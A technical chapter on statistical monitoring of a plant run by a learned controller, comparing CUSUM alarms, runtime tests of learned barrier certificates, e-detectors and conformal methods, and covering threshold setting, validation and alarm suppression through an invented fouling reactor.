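Both designs leave time for cleaning, even if the reactor fouls twice as fast as expected. But autocorrelation has removed most of the CUSUM's advantage over a simple limit. The 24% limit on single readings typically triggers an alarm within the first week of fouling and gives fewer false alarms than the CUSUM with h = 8. The CUSUM's advantage returns when false alarms have to be rare. Raising h to 16 adds only 34 hours to the detection delay. A single-reading limit with a similar false-alarm interval would be close to 22%, which the average reserve reaches 100 hours after it passes 24%.

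On residuals, an allowance of k = 0.25 suits a lasting loss of 4.4 points, not one point. To suit a loss of one point, k would be 0.057, with h at about 17 to keep the same false-alarm interval. The delay given by the formula would then fall from 193 to 146 hours. The real gain is probably smaller, and an allowance this small needs an accurate baseline. With 125 baseline readings, the typical error in the mean alone shifts the residuals by 0.09, more than the allowance, so the score could climb steadily on a clean reactor. With 2,000 readings, the error is 0.02. Until the plant has that much clean data, k = 0.25 is the safer setting.

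## Checking a learned safety certificate during operation

The tests described so far compare the plant with its past behavior. Some learned controllers also come with a safety certificate, a function that is trained together with the controller and bounds the probability of an accident. The bound is no longer guaranteed once the certificate becomes invalid, so it makes sense to test the certificate itself while the plant runs.

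### What a barrier certificate promises

A barrier certificate is a function B of the plant's state that is low far from danger and high close to it. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, require it to meet three conditions:

- B(x) is at least 0 in every state x;
- B(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state;
- from any safe state x, the expected value of B one step later is no higher than B(x).

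If all three hold, a plant that starts in state x0 stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x0). Suppose B(x0) is 0.2. Because B does not rise on average, its average over many runs stays at or below 0.2, even if each run stops when it becomes unsafe. B is at least 1 when a run becomes unsafe and is never negative, so at most one run in five can become unsafe.

Engineers can build the first two conditions into the function. The third depends on how the plant responds, and training checks it only at sampled states. Cao and colleagues penalise rises in B during training, but they use only one observed next state per sample and warn that the result may not be a valid certificate.

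A certificate that was once correct can also become false. If fouling makes the cooling valve less effective, states from which the controller used to recover may now lead, on average, closer to the limit. The monitor can detect this only if B depends on something that fouling changes. For the invented plant, a certificate that used only the reactor temperature would show almost no sign of the fouling.

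### Betting against the certificate

The hypothesis under test is the third condition: given everything observed so far, B does not rise on average. The monitor works as follows.

1. Before each reading, choose a bet λ of zero or more, using past readings only.
2. Take the reading and calculate δ, the change in B since the previous one.
3. Multiply the running evidence M, which starts at 1, by 1 + λδ.
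4. Raise an alarm if M reaches 1/α.

If the hypothesis is true, the factor 1 + λδ averages at most 1, whatever the bet. M is then an e-process, meaning it is never negative and its expected value is at most 1 whenever one stops. Ville's inequality (1939) states that such a process reaches 1/α with probability at most α. With α = 0.05, the alarm comes when M reaches 20. As with B above, if more than 5% of runs reached 20, the average on stopping would exceed 1. An operator can therefore check M after every reading without increasing the risk of a false alarm. Readings may depend on each other, because the hypothesis is already conditional on the past.

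The bet λ determines how quickly M grows when the certificate is false. Cao and colleagues use λ = S/Q, where S is a discounted sum of past changes in B and Q is the discounted sum of their squares. They set λ to zero when S is negative and cap it at the smaller of 100 and 1/B. The 1/B cap keeps the factor from becoming negative.

Suppose B starts at 0.20 and the next six readings are those in the table. Past changes lose 8% of their weight with every reading.

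| Reading | B | Change δ | Bet λ | Factor 1 + λδ | Evidence M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | −0.04 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.18 | +0.02 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.24 | +0.06 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.22 | −0.02 | 4.17 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.30 | +0.08 | 3.96 | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| 6 | 0.36 | +0.06 | 3.33 | 1.20 | 1.45 |

The first bet is zero because there is no history, and the next two are zero because the initial fall still outweighs the later rise. The bets for readings 4 and 6 are at the limit of 1/B, and the bet for reading 5 is S/Q. B has nearly doubled, but the evidence is still far below 20. Such low evidence is reasonable because a certificate that starts at 0.2 allows one run in five to become unsafe.

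A simpler strategy always bets 1/B. The factors then cancel, so M is the current value of B divided by its starting value. In this example, that ratio is 1.8. If B stays below 1 throughout the safe region, M can reach the alarm threshold of 20 before the plant becomes unsafe only if B started below 0.05.

### The forgetting factor and the moving threshold

The 8% discount corresponds to a forgetting factor γ of 0.92. After each reading, S becomes γS + δ and Q becomes γQ + δ², so a change loses half its weight in about eight readings. Without forgetting, S would equal the total change in B since the start, and an earlier fall could hide a recent rise. Forgetting affects only the size of the bets, and M still includes the result of every earlier bet.

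Cao and colleagues also let the threshold vary over an episode, a run of fixed length K. At step t the threshold is a^{K−t}/α. If a is above 1, the threshold starts high and falls to 1/α, so a brief disturbance early in the run rarely triggers an alarm. In their patient setting, with K = 400 and α = 0.05, it falls from about 1,090 to 20, and the false-alarm probability is still at most 5%. If a is below 1, the threshold starts low and rises. In their impatient setting it starts at about 7.4, and the bound on the false-alarm probability increases to 13.6%.

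### Results in simulation and on a robot policy

The main experiment simulated 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. Systems 1 and 2 began with provably valid certificates. The experimenters then made System 2's certificate false by adding a disturbance from step 100 onwards. System 3 had a neural-network controller and a neural-network certificate that was false from the start. The table gives results for the constant threshold of 20.

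| System | Highest alarm rate from any start: adaptive bets | Highest alarm rate from any start: direct | Starts with an alarm rate above 5%: adaptive bets | Starts with an alarm rate above 5%: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, valid | 0.9% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2, valid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 with disturbance, invalid | 92.0% | 100% | 82.1% | 18.1% |
| 3, invalid | 96.3% | 69.4% | 79.0% | 24.0% |

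Direct monitoring did very well from a few starting states where the initial B was tiny, and poorly from most others. Adaptive bets worked from far more starting states but needed tuning. In the disturbed system 2, they were effective only when the fixed cap on λ was at least 100. In system 3, the evidence took about 300 steps to reach the threshold.

The robot trial used π0.5, a pre-trained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The three simulated tasks were opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. Each task had its own certificate, trained on 20 fault-free runs. Cao and colleagues then rotated the arm's commands, in one case also suppressing small ones, or pushed the hand with a constant force. An alarm stopped the arm.

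Without the stop, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. With the stop, it left in 19 runs under the impatient threshold, 40 under the constant threshold and 65 under the patient one. In some runs the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%, and the theoretical bound for this setting (α = 0.1) is 27%. The main experiments did not include a simpler test such as CUSUM, so they do not show whether one would have done as well.

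### Slow loss in a plant that never restarts

The robot runs lasted 15 seconds and their faults were abrupt. The method is much less suited to a reactor that fouls over six weeks, and the first problem is the certificate itself. When the system is in the state where B is lowest, the next value can't be lower, so any random scatter raises B on average and violates the third condition. Both valid certificates in the experiments avoid this because the disturbance disappears when the system is at rest, but a reactor's disturbance never disappears. A reactor's certificate can therefore meet the condition only if B is flat across the whole range of normal operation, and then B does not change while fouling uses up reserve within that range.

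Even if the condition held, a slow loss would provide too little evidence. Suppose B wanders randomly in steps of standard deviation σ, plus a drift of μ per reading. The best possible bets gain about μ²/(2σ²) per reading in the logarithm of M, and B takes (1 − B(x0))/μ readings to reach 1. The total gain before the plant becomes unsafe is therefore about

μ(1 − B(x0))/(2σ²),

which shrinks as the drift slows. For the invented plant, take B = (40 − reserve)/30, which is one-third at the clean mean and 1 at the unsafe limit. Fouling then adds 0.00067 an hour and the hourly scatter is 0.029, so the total is 0.26. An alarm at 20 needs 3.0.

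A weaker form of the third condition suits the reactor better. Cao and colleagues mention that their method extends to certificates whose expected next value is at most cB(x) + b, for constants c and b. In the clean reactor, where each reading retains 0.9 of the previous deviation, the expected next value of this B is 0.9B + 0.033. Testing whether B exceeds that forecast is equivalent to testing the residuals of the previous section. With the largest permitted bets and no scatter, M would reach 20 at around hour 190, practically the same time as the CUSUM with h = 8. But this calculation assumes bets that match the start and speed of the fouling. With γ = 0.92, the bets would depend mainly on about the last 12 hours. Fouling removes only a quarter of a point in that time, so the bets would mostly follow noise. The weaker condition also gives a weaker guarantee, because the bound on the probability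 of an accident generally rises with every hour of operation.

The monitor's evidence restarts at 1 in every episode, but a plant that runs continuously has no natural episodes. If the engineer made each day an episode, the monitor would discard its evidence every midnight, and a 5% false-alarm probability per day would allow a false alarm every 20 days on average. To keep the probability at 5% for a whole year, the engineer would have to raise the daily threshold from 20 to 7,300.

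The guarantee also covers only false alarms and gives no minimum probability of detecting a false certificate. Cao and colleagues point out that the state can move towards the unsafe region without an alarm if the movement is consistent with the certificate. Conversely, about 47% of the runs of the disturbed system 2 raised an alarm under the patient threshold, but none became unsafe. An alarm on the valve reserve is therefore still necessary.

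### Repairing the certificate

After an alarm, engineers can use the recorded data to retrain the certificate, the controller or both. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) tested this on a simulated drone flying among 1,024 others. Its monitor flags every observed state that violates a condition of the certificate. Retraining on the flagged states raised the share of time the drone spent clear of collisions from 93.99% to 99.13%. Retraining only on states that were already unsafe raised it to 96.61%, although it used more states (878 against 548). This suggests that certificate violations contain useful information that unsafe states alone do not.

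The drone's model has no random disturbance, so a single violation is evidence of a problem. In the invented plant, B would rise by chance in about half of all hours, so flagging each rise would be useless. Yu and colleagues don't guarantee that a repaired controller is correct, and they recommend the method for controllers that are already at least 90% safe.

Repairing only the certificate can be misleading. When Cao and colleagues retrained the certificate for the disturbed system 2, the alarm rate fell from 47% to zero, although the disturbance remained. This was harmless because the system never became unsafe, but in a fouled reactor the same procedure would stop the alarm without restoring any cooling. For the robot, they instead corrected the policy's commands, and the number of faulty runs that left the workspace fell from 83 to 1.

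### E-detectors: restarting the evidence at every reading

An e-detector removes the need for episodes. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start a new e-process at every reading and combine them all. If L_t is the newest factor, such as 1 + λδ, the two basic versions are

R_t = L_t·(R_{t−1} + 1) and C_t = L_t·max(C_{t−1}, 1).

One method adds up the e-processes, like the Shiryaev–Roberts test, and the other keeps the largest, like the CUSUM. With a threshold of 740, both are guaranteed to run for at least 740 readings on average before a false alarm. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the normal data keep changing, because at the same threshold it never raises the alarm later than the maximum does.

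Unlike the ordinary CUSUM, this method doesn't require the engineer to know or simulate the distribution of clean readings. Shin and colleagues used it to detect an improvement in a basketball team's results, assuming only that the point difference in a game never exceeds 80. Detection takes longer, however, because a threshold that works for every distribution is usually higher than any particular one needs. For the invented plant's CUSUM, a general bound of this kind raised the required threshold h from 8 to 13.2, which lengthens the noise-free delay on residuals from 193 to 216 hours.

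Shin and colleagues do not assume independent readings, but autocorrelation can still invalidate their guarantee, which requires each factor to average at most 1 given all earlier readings. Suppose an engineer applied the likelihood ratio for a shift of 0.5 to raw valve readings. After a reading two standard deviations from the mean, the next factor would average 2.2 in a clean reactor, and the guarantee would fail. The engineer still has to use residuals or a certificate condition that correctly describes the dependence between readings.

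### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale compares each new reading with all earlier ones, converts its rank into a number between 0 and 1, and bets on these numbers. If the readings are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, the numbers are independent and evenly spread, whatever the distribution of the readings. Autocorrelated valve readings are not exchangeable, so this method also needs residuals, which must be very nearly independent.

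The original version takes longer to detect a change the longer the plant has run normally, because losing bets shrink the evidence before the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, give an example in which the delay is at least about 9% of the preceding normal period, so at least about 900 hours after 10,000 normal hours. They fix this by restarting the evidence at every reading, as an e-detector does. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the guaranteed false-alarm interval. Their version also limits early false alarms. If the guaranteed interval is 10,000 readings, the probability of a false alarm in the first 100 readings is at most 1%.

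Slow fouling causes a second problem, because fouled readings join the pool that later readings are ranked against. If fouling starts when the monitor does, each new reading is ranked against readings that have, on average, half its loss. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) avoids this by ranking against a fixed reference set. It applies a penalty to every bet to allow for errors in that set, so the evidence can grow only once the average rank has moved by more than the penalty. With 2,000 reference readings and 95% confidence in the set, fouling in the invented plant would take about 47 hours to shift the residuals that far. With 125 readings, it would take about 190 hours.

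Liu and colleagues report that when a change followed 4,000 to 8,000 normal readings, their method detected it two to five times faster than earlier conformal methods did. They limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and prove that under this criterion the detection delay must grow with the logarithm of the time before the change. For a reactor that runs for years, limiting how often false alarms occur seems more practical. Unlike a CUSUM, all these methods work without assumptions about the distribution, but they lose the information in the size of a deviation unless the bets recover it.

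### Testing whether the risk exceeds a tolerance

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a monitor that tests for harm directly, because a change in the data may be harmless. The engineer chooses a bounded loss, such as a model's error rate, and a tolerance. The monitor calculates a lower confidence bound on the average loss since deployment and raises an alarm when this exceeds the upper bound on the original loss plus the tolerance. In a test on distorted images of handwritten digits, only one distortion, displacing the image, consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of 10 percentage points.

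The test requires independent readings, although their distribution may drift, and someone has to observe the actual outcomes. In the invented plant, daily readings of valve reserve would be nearly independent. The bigger difficulty is that the test uses the average loss since deployment, which early clean hours hold down. If the reactor runs clean for 1,000 hours before fouling begins, the average loss of reserve passes 2 points only after another 558 hours, even without statistical uncertainty, and by then the current loss is 11 points. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every reading. In the test that started when fouling began, the average would pass 2 points after 200 hours.

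*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests the average risk since deployment. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) treats the harmful shift as a change to detect, with a shorter expected delay for larger increases in risk. Compared with a CUSUM, all these tests avoid alarms from harmless changes but are slow to detect harm that builds up gradually.

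### Conformal forecasts of a violation

The forecasts of Lin and colleagues, described earlier, require no assumption about dependence. Ordinary conformal prediction requires exchangeable data, which rules out most time series. The adaptive version instead adjusts the error level after each forecast's outcome is known. With the settings used earlier, each miss lowers the error level for the next interval by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001, so the changes cancel out when one forecast in ten misses.

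Unlike a CUSUM score, the forecasts give the operator an idea of what lies ahead. But controlling their miss rate does not set the time between false alarms, and the prediction intervals don't accumulate evidence of a small, lasting change. Lin and colleagues also keep adding predictors as conditions change, which makes the forecasts more precise but can also build a slow loss of margin into them.

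### Which of them to run

| Method | Assumption about dependence | Gain over CUSUM | Loss against CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate monitor | the certificate's condition must describe it | tests the safety argument itself | restarts each episode and needs a certificate that was valid |
| E-detector | any, if each factor averages at most 1 given the past | guaranteed false-alarm interval without a known distribution | higher threshold, so a longer delay |
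| Conformal test martingale | readings exchangeable or independent | works for any distribution | uses ranks, and may slow down after a long normal period |
| Risk test | independent readings, possibly drifting | ignores harmless changes | slow when harm builds up gradually |
| Adaptive conformal forecast | none | looks ahead | no false-alarm interval |

The CUSUM on residuals remains the better main alarm for the invented plant, because the engineer can estimate the clean distribution and the loss of margin is gradual. If the controller's supplier provides a certificate, the summed e-detector is a sensible way to monitor it alongside the CUSUM. The e-detector doesn't require operation to be divided into episodes, and its alarm would warn that the supplier's safety bound no longer applies, even if the valve still has plenty of travel left.

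## Setting thresholds and testing the monitor before use

The threshold h must be low enough for the alarm to come in time and high enough to keep false alarms rare across the whole plant. The time limit comes first because the plant's physics and maintenance schedule determine it.

### The deadline

The longest tolerable delay is the time the loss takes to reach the unsafe limit minus the time needed to respond, which is 664 hours in the invented plant. The response time has to include every step from the alarm until the margin is restored. If staff usually take three days to confirm an alarm before they order the cleaning, the longest tolerable delay falls to 592 hours.

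Requiring an average delay below 664 hours is not enough. Suppose one monitor always raises its alarm between hours 100 and 200, and another does so at hour 50 in nine cases out of ten and at hour 1,050 in the tenth. Both average 150 hours, but the second lets one fouling in ten reach the unsafe limit. *Quickest Search for a Change Point* (2018) also objects that minimising the average delay still allows arbitrarily long delays. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of aircraft navigation, where the specification sets a required time-to-alert and a worst-case probability of missing it.

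A better requirement for the invented plant would be that, if fouling begins before the monitor has raised an alarm, the monitor must raise one within 664 hours with a probability of at least 95%. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) gives two versions of such a criterion, one for the worst possible starting time and one for a change after a long normal run. Starting each simulated fouling with the CUSUM score at zero gives the worst case.

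In principle, a deadline changes which test is best. Tajer and Heydari (2026) prove in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* that if only the first reading after a change counts, the best test compares each reading with a limit. For longer windows, the best test on their average criterion adds up the likelihood ratios for only the recent possible starting times of the change, and its threshold depends on the latest readings. A constant threshold becomes nearly optimal when the window is long compared with the time needed to gather the evidence. Here, 664 hours is about three times what the CUSUM needs, so a special test would probably gain little, although the proofs assume independent readings and a sudden change.

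When a change must be detected within a short window, even the best test can miss many changes. In simulations by Tartakovsky and colleagues, shifts of 1.2 standard deviations lasted 20 readings on average, and the probability of a false alarm in any 20 readings was limited to 0.1%. The optimal test caught 56% of the shifts before they ended, and a simple moving sum caught 47%.

### Estimating the probability

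The engineer estimates the probability that an alarm comes in time by simulating many cases of fouling and counting the timely alarms. If 190 of 200 alarms are timely, the estimate is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 98%, so the requirement may not be met. If every alarm is timely, 59 runs are enough to show a probability of at least 95% with 95% confidence, because a monitor that misses one run in twenty has less than a 5% chance of catching all 59. Showing at least 99% at the same confidence takes 299 runs with no misses. The runs must have independent noise and weather, so overlapping stretches of one plant record do not count as separate runs.

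A run without an alarm is a miss, but scoring software can count it as a detection. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Zabolotnii, 2026) withdrew a set of published detection rates because the code had recorded such runs as detections at the last reading. Correct scoring reduced the new method's detection rate from 100% to 2% on SKAB, a set of industrial sensor data, and from 100% to 60% on NASA's bearing vibration data. The rival methods had been scored correctly, so the error favoured only the new method.

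### A false-alarm budget for the whole plant

If a plant monitors 200 independent signals and each gives a false alarm every 740 hours on average, the plant will have one about every 3.7 hours. To limit the whole plant to one false alarm a month (720 hours), the interval for each signal must be 200 × 720 = 144,000 hours, or more than 16 years.

By Siegmund's approximation, raising h from 8 to 18.4 gives the CUSUM on residuals with k = 0.25 that false-alarm interval, which is 195 times as long as before. The noise-free delay in the invented plant rises only from 193 to 236 hours.

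The false-alarm interval grows exponentially with h. On a clean plant the score tends to fall, so reaching a higher threshold takes a less likely run of high readings. With k = 0.25, adding 1.4 to h doubles the interval. After a real change the score tends to rise, so a higher threshold delays the alarm only by the time the score takes to climb the extra distance. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) confirmed in simulation that the delay after a sudden shift grows in proportion to the logarithm of the interval. The added delay is even smaller on a ramp, where doubling the number of signals to 400 would delay the alarm by only about 5 more hours.

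Making false alarms rare delays detection much more when the limit applies to single readings. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers a design with 100,000 channels, each tested once a second, and an allowance of one false alert in ten days. The limits have to be 6.79 standard deviations from the mean, which can make slow faults hard to detect, according to the paper. In the invented plant, a limit that far below the mean would be at a reserve of 16.4%, and the average reserve would not reach it until hour 679, after the deadline.

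*Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* (2022) notes that the time to a false alarm is approximately exponential. A monitor that averages one false alarm a month would therefore have none in about 37% of months and four or more in about 2%. Tartakovsky and colleagues warn that when the times are far from exponential, a long average interval does not guarantee a low probability of a false alarm in any given week.

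The budget should also account for the share of alarms that are real. If the plant has two real losses and twelve false alarms a year, 86% of its alarms are false. Reducing the false alarms to one a year would lower that share to a third. This change would require h = 23.4 and delay the alarm in the invented plant by another 16 hours, to hour 252. The longer delay seems worth accepting at the expected rate of fouling.

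Controlling the share of false alarms directly is harder. In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out that any monitor with a finite false-alarm interval will eventually raise an alarm on a healthy plant, and at that moment all its alarms are false. They instead propose a limit on the error that grows in proportion to the expected monitoring time. To allow an average of at most one false detection per 720 hours across 200 signals, their simplest procedure sets every e-detector's threshold at 144,000, as before. Another procedure lowers the threshold when there is evidence of change in several signals at once.

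### Correlated signals

Signals in the same plant are rarely independent. Warm cooling water, for example, opens many valves at once, and a correction for water temperature never removes the whole effect. Correlation between signals makes false alarms arrive in groups, with longer quiet periods between them. It doesn't change the average number of false alarms, which is the sum of the averages for the individual signals.

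If operators treat a group of alarms as one event, the threshold calculated for independent signals is higher than necessary. Suppose the 200 signals form 20 groups whose members always give false alarms together. Limiting false alarms to one event a month then requires only 14,400 hours between false alarms on each signal. The threshold h falls to 13.8, and the alarm in the invented plant comes at hour 219 instead of 236. Real signals fall somewhere between full independence and always alarming together.

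*Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) describes a related problem with the Šidák correction, a standard adjustment for running many independent tests. The correction is too cautious when the tests are highly correlated, so the paper instead simulates the monitor and sets thresholds that limit the probability of any false alarm within a moving window. A plant could do the same by drawing blocks of baseline data from the same hours for all 200 signals, which preserves the correlation between them. Dandapanthula and Ramdas's method allows dependence between signals without simulation, but only if each e-detector remains valid given the readings of all the other signals. An e-detector that does not account for the shared water temperature may not meet that condition.

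### What an estimated baseline does to the threshold

The calculation so far assumes that the engineer knows the clean mean exactly. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) reports simulations of a CUSUM designed for a false-alarm interval of 100 readings, with the mean and standard deviation estimated from 50 independent readings. In more than 20% of cases, the actual interval was below 50. When only the mean was estimated, the error still had a substantial effect with 1,000 readings.

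The problem is worse for longer intervals because the error enters the exponent. A 2,000-hour baseline typically leaves an error of 0.02 standard deviations in the residuals. In the unfavourable direction, an error of that size shortens a 738-hour interval by about 20% and a 144,000-hour interval by nearly half.

The table applies Siegmund's approximation to the 144,000-hour design. It accounts only for errors in the mean, and errors in φ and the standard deviation add to these.

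| Baseline, clean hours | Actual interval if the mean is one standard error too low or too high, hours | h that gives at least 144,000 hours with 90% confidence | Alarm, fouling at 0.04 points an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 10,000 or 2.7 million | 30.5 | hour 170 |
| 2,000 | 78,000 or 270,000 | 20.4 | hour 149 |
| Mean known exactly | 144,000 | 18.4 | hour 144 |
| *Latest useful alarm* | | | *hour 164* |

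With only 125 hours of baseline data, the threshold needed to control false alarms is too high to detect the faster fouling in time. With 2,000 hours, raising the threshold to control false alarms delays detection by 5 hours.

The table also shows why averaging over possible baselines is misleading. One lucky baseline with an interval of 2.7 million hours raises the average far above the target, but an engineer with the unlucky baseline still gets a false alarm from that signal every 14 months. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) notes that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average interval gets longer. Gandy and Kvaløy instead used a bootstrap to choose a threshold that meets the target for, say, 90% of possible baselines, and found that this delayed detection only slightly. If the readings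 are autocorrelated, the bootstrap has to resample blocks of consecutive readings.

Common rules for baseline size are hard to follow here. *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) and *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) both recommend at least 100 samples, or 500 readings in their examples, which use five readings per sample. The invented plant would need 9,500 clean hours, more than a year, to estimate the mean as precisely as 500 independent readings would.

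Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, defend a different solution, the self-starting CUSUM, which updates its mean and standard deviation with every reading. Its average false-alarm interval is exactly as designed if the readings are independent and normal and the user collects fresh warm-up data after every alarm. They argue that the interval for any one baseline is then irrelevant, because nobody keeps that baseline. This is sound for their method but does not apply to a plant that runs for months on one baseline. If fouling began early, the self-starting mean would also shift with it and hide part of the change.

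The readings may not be normally distributed either. Chatterjee and Qiu (2009), in *Distribution-Free Cumulative Sum Control Charts Using Bootstrap-Based Control Limits*, found that the actual interval between false alarms can then be much shorter or longer than the designed one. Their bootstrap method removes most of this error, but 2,000 hours of data contain little information about false alarms that should happen once in 16 years, so setting a threshold for such a long interval always involves some extrapolation.

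### Replaying past plant data

The easiest way to validate the monitor is to run it over old records as if they were arriving live, using a baseline from a separate period. Mathieu and colleagues did this with sunspot counts from 1981 to 2019. Their monitor detected the major deviations that experts had already identified by hand, as well as many small, persistent shifts that nobody had noticed.

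Old records usually show when someone dealt with a loss of margin, but seldom when the loss began. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) therefore measures lead time from the monitor's first threshold crossing to the customer's fault report. It compares that lead time with the time needed to act, and scores an undetected fault as zero. For the invented plant, the engineer would check whether each past fouling produced an alarm at least 336 hours before the reserve reached 10%. If a crew cleaned the reactor before then, the engineer would have to extrapolate the trend to estimate when the reserve would have reached 10%.

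There are often too few past foulings to test the monitor on. Adding artificial ramps to clean records provides more test cases, but it can give badly wrong results because the recorded controller never responds to the ramp. For example, adding 0.01 °C an hour to the recorded temperature produces an error of 5 °C after 500 hours, which any chart would detect, but in the real plant the controller would hold the error at 0.002 °C. Subtracting a ramp from the recorded valve reserve is more realistic, but it still leaves out any change in the valve's effectiveness and any cooling that the controller would shift to another actuator. Records from before the learned controller was installed also don't show how it would respond, since operators or a PID loop were compensating at the time.

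### Slow ramps with the controller in the loop

The main test of detection therefore needs a simulator in which the exact version of the learned controller that the plant will use responds to the fault. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) illustrates the difference this makes with two neural networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a runway. Tested alone, one had a small bias on one side of the centreline and the other had large errors on the opposite side. With the steering controller in the loop, both performed satisfactorily because the controller tolerated the errors.

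The engineer should inject fouling at several rates, including one so fast that the monitor fails. The table gives the noise-free delay for h = 18.4, as a guide to the delays to expect in the simulations.

| Fouling, points an hour | Unsafe limit reached | Latest useful alarm | Expected alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | hour 2,000 | hour 1,664 | hour 397 |
| 0.02 | hour 1,000 | hour 664 | hour 236 |
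| 0.04 | hour 500 | hour 164 | hour 144 |
| 0.05 | hour 400 | hour 64 | hour 124 |

At 0.04 points an hour, the expected alarm comes 20 hours before the deadline, but random variation could still make it late. A simple lower bound puts the probability of an alarm in time at about 80%. The true probability is higher, but only simulation can establish whether it reaches 95%. At 0.05 points an hour, even h = 8 would give an alarm at hour 96, which is too late. Retuning the test cannot fix this, but a standing contract that gets a cleaning crew on site sooner could.

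Good results in a simulator may not carry over to the plant. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) compared detectors of deliberately caused disturbances on a simulated process and a real plant, using a fixed false-alarm budget. Detection was worse on the real plant, and neural-network detectors did worst there. Detectors that did relatively well on one process tended to do so on the other, so a simulator is more useful for choosing between monitors than for predicting their detection rates. The published Tennessee Eastman results come from a simulator, so they too may not predict detection rates on a real plant.

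Simulators also contain only the faults that someone thought to program. The simulated plant in *OperAItor* passes 178 automated tests, including checks that material balances hold during leaks and feed changes. According to the paper, these tests support the simulator's numerical consistency but not its fidelity to a real plant, and the safety findings apply only to the faults the paper defines. One partial remedy is to cause faults physically, as in *Statistical process monitoring of a multiphase flow facility*, which used an industrial-scale test rig with changing operating conditions. In the invented plant, staff could partly close a hand valve in the cooling-water line, which would force the controller to open its own valve further.

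### Sensor drift as a separate case

Sensor drift needs separate test runs and a separate pass criterion because it can make the valve reserve rise. If the temperature sensor in the simple loop drifts until it reads 3 °C low after 1,000 hours, the reserve rises by 0.006 points an hour and the CUSUM for falling reserve stays near zero. A second CUSUM for rising reserve would raise an alarm at about hour 594, when the sensor is already 1.8 °C off. This CUSUM would count as an additional signal in the false-alarm budget.

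If the reactor fouls at the same time, the reserve falls by only 0.014 points an hour, and the alarm is expected at hour 307 instead of hour 236. The engineer should therefore simulate drift both alone and with fouling, and evaluate the comparison with the independent sensor or heat balance separately from the CUSUM. Adding the drift to recorded temperatures would again be misleading, because the recorded valve positions would not respond to it.

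### A trial without alarms

In the last test, the monitor runs on the live plant but shows operators nothing. An engineer outside the control room reviews every alarm it would have raised and passes on any that turn out to be real.

If no false alarm occurs in three months, the engineer can be 95% confident that the plant-wide rate is at most one a month, provided that alarms occur independently. The trial is too short to check directly that a single signal averages 16 years between false alarms, so the monitor can also run a copy of each CUSUM with the threshold h lowered to 8. Each copy should cross that threshold about once every 738 hours, which gives about 585 crossings across 200 signals in three months, or about three per signal. A signal with many more than three probably has a poor baseline.

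A signal that never crosses its threshold is also worth checking, because a broken monitor raises no false alarms either. Zabolotnii found that clipping extreme values had left the detector unable to respond at any threshold in 60% of the trials on one data set. Engineers can test the monitor by artificially lowering the valve reserve in a copy of the live data, so that the controller's input is unaffected, and checking that the score still rises and the alarm reaches the right person.

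A short trial is unlikely to reveal rare faults. A fault that occurs once in ten years has only about a 2.5% chance of appearing in a three-month trial. Its results also apply only to the controller version tested, so the engineer should at least repeat the simulated ramps after an update.

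## How operators and software suppress alarms, and what that does to detection

A monitor that passes every test before use can still fail if nobody sees its alarm or acts on it. Alarm suppression is anything that keeps a justified alarm from being raised, shown or acted on. Operators mostly suppress alarms with ordinary control-system functions, which they need to handle alarms that don't matter.

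### The forms it takes

| Form | What happens | Effect on the slow loss in the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging without action | the operator stops the sound and carries on | the test still works, but nobody orders cleaning |
| Shelving | the operator hides one alarm for a set time | a delay no longer than the time on the shelf |
| Disabling | someone switches the alarm off until further notice | the loss may go unnoticed up to the unsafe limit |
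| Raised limit | someone moves the limit closer to the danger | large for a single-reading limit, small for a CUSUM |
| Delay timer | the alarm waits until the reading has stayed past the limit for a set time | almost none if the timer runs for minutes |
| Deadband | the alarm clears only when the reading has moved back past the limit by a set amount | almost none |
| Suppression by operating state | software switches the alarm off during start-up or other chosen states | no warning in those states |
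| Grouping or ranking by AI | software moves some alarms down the list or into a summary | a slow loss is likely to rank low |
| Self-updating baseline | software treats recent readings as the new normal | can hide the loss completely |

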